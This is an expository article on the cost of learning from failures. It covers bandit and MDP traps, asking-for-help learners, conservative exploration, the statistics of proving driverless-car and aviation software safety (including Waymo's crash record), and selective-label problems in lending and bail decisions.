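An operator could also settle the question with an A/B test. The sample-size formula for such tests, with the two variances written out separately, gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times 0.99 + 0.02\times 0.98)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

trials of each option. The operator should expect about 23 failures from the better option and 46 from the worse one.

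If a failure is a skipped song, nobody notices the test. Now let the options be two versions of a car's emergency braking software, and let a failure be a death. The same test kills 69 people, 23 more than if every car had run the better version. The arithmetic hasn't changed, but no carmaker could defend the experiment. (A trial of two treatments for a deadly disease can be defensible at the same death rates, because the patients are in danger whether or not they take part.)

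Regret includes the 23 extra deaths only as 23 units of lost reward. If the carmaker then installs the better version and its cars face another million emergencies, average regret falls to about 0.00002 per emergency, which is an excellent result by the usual standard.

### Traps

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only the round in which the learner makes it. To study choices with lasting effects, researchers use a Markov decision process. The learner is always in some state, and each action brings a reward and affects how likely each state is to come next. A trap is a state, or a group of states, that the learner can never leave.

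*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the learner can't know which is which before trying one. If it picks wrongly, its regret after $T$ steps is $T-1$, which is close to the maximum possible. Choosing by coin toss halves this regret on average, and no method can guarantee a lower average, because the first choice can't be undone.

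Most guarantees in this field therefore either assume there are no traps or leave a trap's lasting harm out of the score. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, in what researchers call an ergodic or communicating environment. Others assume that the learner is reset from time to time, as when a chess program loses and starts a new game. Others allow traps but score each action only against the best action still available. Under that scoring, a navigation app that has sent a car into a river gets full marks for whatever it does next, because no action still available would be any better.

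Ordinary exploration does very badly if the assumption is false. The epsilon-greedy video feed lost only some clicks by choosing at random 2% of the time. Suppose a learner explores at the same rate, but one action in 1,000 is a trap. The learner has a 0.002% chance of entering the trap in each round. It will last 50,000 rounds on average, and its chance of surviving a million is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion.

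### The cost of trying everything

One might hope that a learner could avoid traps if its designers asked less of it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that one natural way of asking less doesn't help. They study agents that need not make up for past mistakes. Such an agent only has to do, in the end, as well as anyone could from its present position:

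$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened to the agent up to time $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected future reward under its own policy, and $V^*$ is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from that point. Both values give later rewards less weight and range from 0 to 1. The guarantee must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments with traps.

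The theorem makes one assumption about the agent's actual environment, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". The conclusion is that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent stops having recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for being unable to destroy itself.

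To see why, imagine that the agent comes across an unmarked switch again and again, has pressed it five times, and means never to press it again. Another possible environment behaves exactly like the real one for the first five presses, but pays the maximum reward for ever after the sixth. Nothing in the agent's experience can distinguish the two. If it really is in the other environment, it falls short of the best possible result for as long as it leaves the switch alone, and the guarantee covers that environment as well. So it has to press a sixth time. The same argument then applies to the seventh press and to every later one. If each press has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $k$ presses is at most

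$$(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

which goes to zero as the presses pile up. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to approach the best possible result on average over time. One such agent uses a general form of Thompson sampling, the method that recommenders can use to try out new videos.

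#### How far the theorem reaches

No recommender or driving system in use has this guarantee, and none needs it. Engineers rule out most of the strange environments that the theorem allows for, because they have good reason to think that a sixth press will be like the first five. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent's destruction takes. If each press carries a one-in-a-million risk, the agent needs about 700,000 presses to reach even odds of destruction, and it may wait any length of time between presses. Cohen and colleagues also admit that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

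An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee and acting on what it believes is likely. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, or else gives nothing forever, which the agent initially believes has a 50% chance of being true. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103, and another try isn't worth losing the safe reward. The agent then stops exploring, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

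The theorem shows that nobody can build an agent that is certain to master every possible world and also stays safe in a dangerous one. It doesn't predict that a particular machine will wreck itself. Faster computers won't remove the conflict, because it comes from the guarantee itself, however the agent meets it. A safe learner needs information that it didn't get by trying things, and researchers have concentrated on two sources, a policy already known to be safe and a person the agent can ask.

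### Exploring within a margin of a safe policy

Wu and colleagues start from a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time while it tests new versions of its website. It has a default version with a known average reward $\mu_0$. If $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the version it uses in round $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share it is willing to lose, the rule is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

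The left side minus the right side is the budget. Every round with the default version adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and a poor alternative uses it up. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, works like this:

1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each version from the results so far.
2. It picks out the version with the highest upper end, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after using that version, taking the lower end of the range for every alternative.
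4. If the budget would stay at zero or above, it uses the version. Otherwise it uses the default.

With $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested version might earn nothing, so trying it uses 0.45 of the budget, and the company can try it in one round out of ten. As good results come in, the lower end of the range rises. Once it passes 0.45, further trials no longer use up the budget.

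With $K$ alternatives, the regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows very slowly with $n$. The first term is what an unrestricted algorithm would pay anyway, and the second is the price of caution. Since the second term hardly grows with time, a company that runs the algorithm for long enough barely notices it. In simulations with a 10% margin, the average regret did eventually come close to that of the unrestricted algorithm. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better. The company doesn't even have to know the default's average reward in advance, as learning it along the way costs little extra.

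This works well for revenue, but it would be a strange rule for lives because the budget lets past successes offset later failures. Suppose a trip counts as 1 if everybody survives and 0 if there is a fatal crash, and the existing driving program almost never crashes. With a 10% margin, 100 safe trips would allow 11 trips with a new program that might crash every time. To protect passengers, the operator would have to shrink the margin to something like one in a million. The first test trip would then have to wait for about a million ordinary ones, and the loss due to caution in the formula would be 100,000 times higher than at 10%.

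Later work has changed when the rule applies. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a looser version, in which a manager checks the total only every few days. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter one, where the expected reward in every round must be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the default's, so good rounds can no longer offset a terrible one. The learner therefore needs some information about an action before trying it. The paper assumes that rewards depend linearly on an action's features, which lets results from one action carry over to others. Because the rule still concerns expected reward, an action that does slightly better than the default in most rounds but kills someone once in 10,000 rounds can satisfy it, unless the designers count a death as an enormous loss.

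Returning to the default is also less of a safeguard once actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that after some exploring, the learner may be in a very different state from the one the default policy would have reached. The default's good record comes from the states it normally visits, so it may not help in the new one, just as cautious driving habits don't help once the car is in a creek.

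### Asking a mentor

If the learner can't safely try an action, it can ask someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor for a while and watch. They prove that it hands over control less and less often and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

In a test of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored better than the mentor and better than three agents with the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This is a toy problem, and the proof doesn't guarantee safety, because Mentee can still enter a trap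 while doing what it wrongly estimates to be best.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make safety itself the goal. In their model, $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of getting through round $t$ without a catastrophe if the learner takes action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$. The learner wants to survive every round, so the chances multiply. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the regret is

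$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is the mentor's chance of surviving all $T$ rounds minus the learner's. The product is much less forgiving than an average. A learner with a 99.999% chance of surviving each round looks almost perfect, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is about 0.005%.

The learner never sees these chances, only what the mentor does when asked. It therefore needs some way to apply the mentor's answer in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that if an action is right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one:

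$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The right side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually hold for a 3.1 mm spot.

Even this is not enough in general. Suppose a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many small sections, each with its own correct action. An answer about one section doesn't help the learner in the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Similarity keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but with far more rounds than sections, the small risks add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

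The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. The learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies from that family. It asks the mentor in a few randomly chosen rounds and gives more weight to the candidates that match the mentor's answers. In other rounds, it uses a candidate to choose an action and checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If so, it goes ahead, and if not, it asks. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the learner asks go to zero.

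#### Irreversible changes and rewards

The 2024 model only requires the learner to avoid ruinous errors, which a car could do by never leaving the garage. In the 2025 paper that posed the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to learners that also have to earn rewards, in an environment with traps and no resets. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but then acts independently, so a learner that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven scores very badly. They prove that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks questions less and less often. As far as they know, nobody had proved this before for environments with infinitely many states.

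The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a learner with one measurement would ask in about 3% of a million rounds. With ten measurements it would ask in 53%, and with 100 in 93%. Even over a billion rounds, the learner with ten measurements would still ask in 39%. A self-driving car's cameras supply far more than 100 measurements. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that training on stored examples beforehand would greatly reduce the number of questions.

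The method also needs a perfect way to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has. Situations that look similar have similar risks only if their descriptions include whatever makes the risks differ. In Hickory, the map still showed the road over the bridge as open, so a route across the creek looked like thousands of safe routes and the app would have had no reason to ask for help.

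The mentor also has to be safe, because the learner is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. A human driver who didn't know about the collapse would have approved the route. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application at all. A mentor who is safe but not very skilled is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that, in environments with a limited number of states, the learner can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes picks the best one.

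Some states are irreversible for a machine but not for a person. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table and can't reach it. The paper's simulated robots learned to recognise and avoid such states, and to call for help when they got into one anyway. They needed less practice and fewer rescues than robots trained with earlier methods. This approach is useful in a laboratory, where somebody can pick the object up and put it back.

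When no mentor is available, a learner might still learn from experiences that were bad but not fatal. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, and they leave it for future work. In the invented bridge example, it would mean learning from the 19 drivers in 20 who stop in time.

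## How much use it takes to detect a rare failure

Even a dangerous system will probably get through a short period without killing anyone. This matters to a company that can't accept fatal errors as a way to learn, because it might instead try to earn trust through a clean record, running the system carefully and relaxing after enough days without a death. The rarer a failure has to be, the longer the system must run without one before the record is good evidence of safety.

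### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. By convention, analysts rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so taking logarithms gives

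$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trips without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about $3/n$ per trip, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 crash-free trips, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. One crash in $n$ trips raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

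The rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, so applying it to three thousand trips in dry weather gives no upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

### Comparing a driverless car with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this arithmetic for driverless cars at RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its operator needs

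$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would have a 5% chance of causing none and passing this test. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

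An operator who wants to show that the car is better needs far more driving. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ is the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

It follows the same logic as the sample-size formula for A/B tests, except that it treats the human rate as known. The table shows what it requires for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers.

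| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the car is no worse | Miles to show that a 20% safer car is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". They also consider their figures optimistic, because the human death rate changes over time. In America, it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

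Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles if it is much safer. With 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of proving that the car beats the 2013 rate, and the proof would hold with up to two deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers can't "drive their way to safety" applies mainly to proof before release, when only a small test fleet is on the road.

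### Software in aircraft and reactors

Aviation engineers had faced a harder version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, examines programs whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. One test computer would take about 1.1 million years to run that long, and 10,000 computers running side by side would still need 114 years.

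Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could make a program reliable enough by testing it until it fails, fixing the bug and testing again. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first version of one program failed on 98% of inputs, and the sixth version failed on less than 0.1%. On the fitted trend, each repair divided the failure rate by about four.

Each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before. To meet the aviation target, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A process that learns from failures slows down as it succeeds, because each fix leaves fewer failures to learn from.

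Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 16 days. By the rule of three, an operator could show that a reactor's shutdown system fails in no more than one emergency in 1,000 by simulating about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. The simulated emergencies would have to resemble real ones, and someone would need to know the right response to each.

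Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of a program's failure rate $\lambda$ and treats every value as equally plausible. If the program then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $x$ hours is

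$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+x)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion. To believe it will last a billion hours, an assessor needs either a test of about that length or strong reasons for confidence before testing. Littlewood's later work *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

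An aircraft's software may well fail less than once in a billion hours, and years of service across a large fleet may eventually provide good evidence that it does. But testers can't produce that evidence before the aircraft carries passengers.

### What prior evidence adds

Developers know more about a car than how many miles it has driven. Engineers have also inspected the design, tested the parts and run the software through simulated accidents. A researcher whose group at City, University of London, reanalysed Kalra and Paddock's problem makes this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. The group asked how much the miles driven add to the confidence developers already have.

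The answer depends on what they are worried about. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car is ten times safer than a human driver, but see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it twice as dangerous. If the car then drives 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flaw}) = \frac{0.1\,e^{-2.18}}{0.1\,e^{-2.18} + 0.9\,e^{-0.109}} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The exponents are the average number of deaths each version of the car would cause in 100 million miles. Using the rule of three, which ignores the engineers' earlier work, we could conclude only that the death rate is at most about 2.8 times the human rate. A much shorter drive is therefore informative when combined with prior evidence.

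Now suppose the engineers are considering a smaller difference. They are 90% sure that the car is 20% safer than a human driver, and they see a 10% chance that it is 20% more dangerous. The same 100 million miles would lower that 10% only to 6.7%. Almost all of their confidence would still come from the evidence they had before the drive, and if they had misjudged that evidence, they would be unlikely to discover this from the driving. The City researcher also says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

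Waymo, the robotaxi company, has such prior evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that people cause. The simulations can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause, since none of those were in the historical record.

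### Why updates weaken the record

When engineers change the software, they have to decide how much of the old version's driving record applies to the new one. All of it applies if the two versions behave alike, but very little may apply if they behave differently in the situations that kill people.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace, and gets new software every six weeks, an interval chosen for illustration. Each version then drives 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, more than 11 times the human rate in 2013. To reach 275 million miles on one version, the operator would have to leave the software unchanged for well over a year.

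A less drastic approach is to count part of the old record. If each version drives $M$ miles and a share $c$ of all earlier evidence carries over at each update, then however long the fleet drives, its usable evidence can never exceed

$$M + cM + c^2M + \dots = \frac{M}{1-c}.$$

If $M$ is 24 million and 90% carries over, the ceiling is 240 million miles, so the fleet never reaches 275 million. If half carries over, the ceiling is 48 million. Splitting each update into ten smaller ones doesn't help if together they change the software just as much, because the share lost over six weeks stays the same. This is only a rough model, but it shows how the frequent changes that improve a product can also weaken the evidence that it is safe.

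If no update ever made the car more dangerous, the old record would understate the new version's safety, and the operator could count every mile. But the operator would need evidence for that, even if updates mostly fix faults. At Microsoft, about a third of tested product ideas made things worse. Carmakers check safety software far more carefully than a company checks a web page, but a repair can still cause trouble somewhere else.

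Engineers can also replay recorded drives through the new software and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the decisions match, they have good reason to count the old version's miles as evidence about the new one. But once the new software decides differently, the recording soon becomes unreliable, because the other drivers were reacting to what the old version did. Replays also can't include a dangerous situation that the fleet hasn't met yet.

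Waymo's main safety comparison pools the driving of all its software and hardware versions. The company says that splitting up the miles would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving carries the most weight because the fleet has grown. Its mileage supports the second point, as 37% of all its driverless miles up to June 2026 came from the first half of that year. Waymo uses separate tests and criteria to assess each new software version before release, and doesn't rely on the pooled record to approve it.

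### What Waymo's crash record has settled

Waymo has now driven enough miles to test these arguments. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, an early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

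Waymo's September 2026 record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
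| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front-to-rear crash with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

All of these counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 58. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is between about 85% and 99%. The percentages have also been stable. For the first three outcomes, Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82% at 220 million.

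The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo counts them among the serious crashes but doesn't report them separately, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Its total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. The threshold also comes from the national rate on all kinds of road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them.

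Some results for single cities are also weaker evidence than they look. In Atlanta, Waymo's figures show no crashes with a serious injury or death over 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. But human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so they would have had a 15% chance of having none.

#### Does the record survive updates?

For serious injuries, Waymo's fleet is large enough to overcome much of the problem with updates. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles where Waymo operates. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that a new version is no worse than human drivers if it drove about 14 million miles without such a crash. The fleet would cover that distance in less than four weeks at its current pace.

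The newest data seem to support this. Waymo's running totals for March and June suggest that human drivers would have had about eight crashes with a serious injury or death in those three months, while Waymo added none to its total of three. The calculation is rough, because Waymo revised its human benchmark between the two editions and leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Still, the safety record doesn't come only from old software.

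Showing that a new version is no worse than the previous one is much harder. At Waymo's current crash rates, 24 million miles would produce about 16 injury crashes. If an update doubled that to 32, engineers would probably notice. Over the same distance, the expected number of crashes with a serious injury or death is only 0.27, and if an update doubled that rate, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing none.

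#### The human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the benchmark's injury crash count to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

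Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, argues that this makes the average human driver far too low a standard for driverless cars. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate, but it can compare its cars with newer vehicles, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest models. Modern equipment therefore explains little of the difference, but drunk driving might still explain part of it.

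The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

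The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The figure might also mean that Waymo reduces minor crashes less than serious ones, since the company reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

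IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those competitors can calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, but it acknowledges that this doesn't measure the crash rate. A company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many of them.

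### Near misses and hard braking

If deaths are too rare to count, an operator can count a more frequent event that tends to accompany them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock, the safety consultant Bishop (2016) proposed counting all crashes. He argued that seat belts and airbags will stop most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. On that basis, about a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car is as good as a human driver.

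Bishop's shortcut works only if the same share of crashes is serious for both kinds of driver, and Waymo's figures show that the shares differ. The human benchmark has one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 with any injury. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which are usually less severe than head-on ones. Here the shortcut made Waymo look worse than it was. But counting all crashes could make a system look much safer than it was if it drove smoothly in traffic but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at night.

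Near misses are more frequent still. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) examined recordings from about 100 ordinary cars, in which near crashes outnumbered crashes by roughly ten to one. The frequencies of the two tended to rise and fall together. Using near crashes gave more precise estimates of risk but generally understated how dangerous a given factor was. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study is reasonable evidence that near misses predict crashes in general, but weak evidence that they predict deaths.

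For a new kind of driver, the operator also has to establish the link afresh. If $\lambda_{\text{near}}$ is the rate of near misses and $\rho$ is the share of dangerous situations that end in a death for each near miss, the death rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{death}} = \rho\,\lambda_{\text{near}}.$$

A million miles may be enough to measure $\lambda_{\text{near}}$ well. But the operator can estimate $\rho$ for its own cars only from deaths. Without any, it has to use a value from human drivers or older software. A software update can also change $\rho$ without changing the number of near misses.

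Hard braking is the easiest stand-in to collect, because phones and cars can log it automatically, but it is ambiguous. A car may brake hard because it followed too closely, or because it reacted well to a child who ran into the road. If engineers rewarded the software for braking less, they might get a gentler ride and more collisions. A car that never detects the child doesn't brake at all, so a count of hard braking misses its most dangerous failure.

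Signals such as hard braking are more useful for finding a particular hazard than for proving that a whole system is safe. If three cars brake hard at the same unlit crossing, an engineer can inspect the crossing without knowing how often hard braking leads to a death.

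## Errors that never come back as data

Road deaths are rare, but somebody records each one. Other errors leave no record, however often they happen. If a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant never gets the chance to repay it, so nothing in the lender's data shows that the refusal was a mistake. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because a refused loan never produces a repayment record.

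### The refused applicant

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that appear in the data only when someone has made a certain decision. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*.$$

In the bail example, $Y^*$ is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear after release and 0 if he would appear, and $Z$ is 1 if the judge releases him and 0 if not. A recorded 0 can therefore mean either that a released defendant came to court or that the judge kept him in jail. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this ambiguity also makes a new system hard to evaluate, because the test data come from the decisions the system is supposed to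 improve.

Retraining corrects wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. Suppose a lender breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay. It makes 20 trial loans in each of many small groups of applicants, and stops lending to any group in which fewer than 17 repay. A group in which 90% would repay still has a 13% chance of failing the trial by chance, and a group in which only 75% would repay has a 23% chance of passing. The lender keeps lending to the groups that passed, so new defaults soon show which of them are below break-even. It makes no more loans to the groups that failed, so every retraining uses the same 20 loans from each and leads to another refusal. After a few years, nearly all the remaining errors are wrongful refusals, and the lender's records show good repayment rates on the loans it made.

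A new video with an unlucky start has the same problem, but a recommender can show it again with little harm. A lender can also approve, at random, a few applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept that some will default. A judge can't reasonably release defendants at random to collect data, because other people would bear the risk.

Judges also notice things that never enter the data, such as whether a defendant's family has come to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical written records. The judge releases the 60 who seem most reliable, and 10% of them fail to appear. Of the 40 he jails, 40% would have failed to appear. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for everyone with that record, but the rate for all 100 would have been 22%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors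 leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a partial remedy that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases at random, all its judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear, while a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 75 fail to appear. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, researchers let it pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. The court knows whether those 100 appeared, because the lenient judge released them. If 30 of them failed to appear, jailing all 100 would have left 60 failures among 800 releases, 15 fewer than the stricter judge had.

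This comparison tests the lenient judge's refusals combined with the algorithm's, so it can't show whether the algorithm would be right to release any of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

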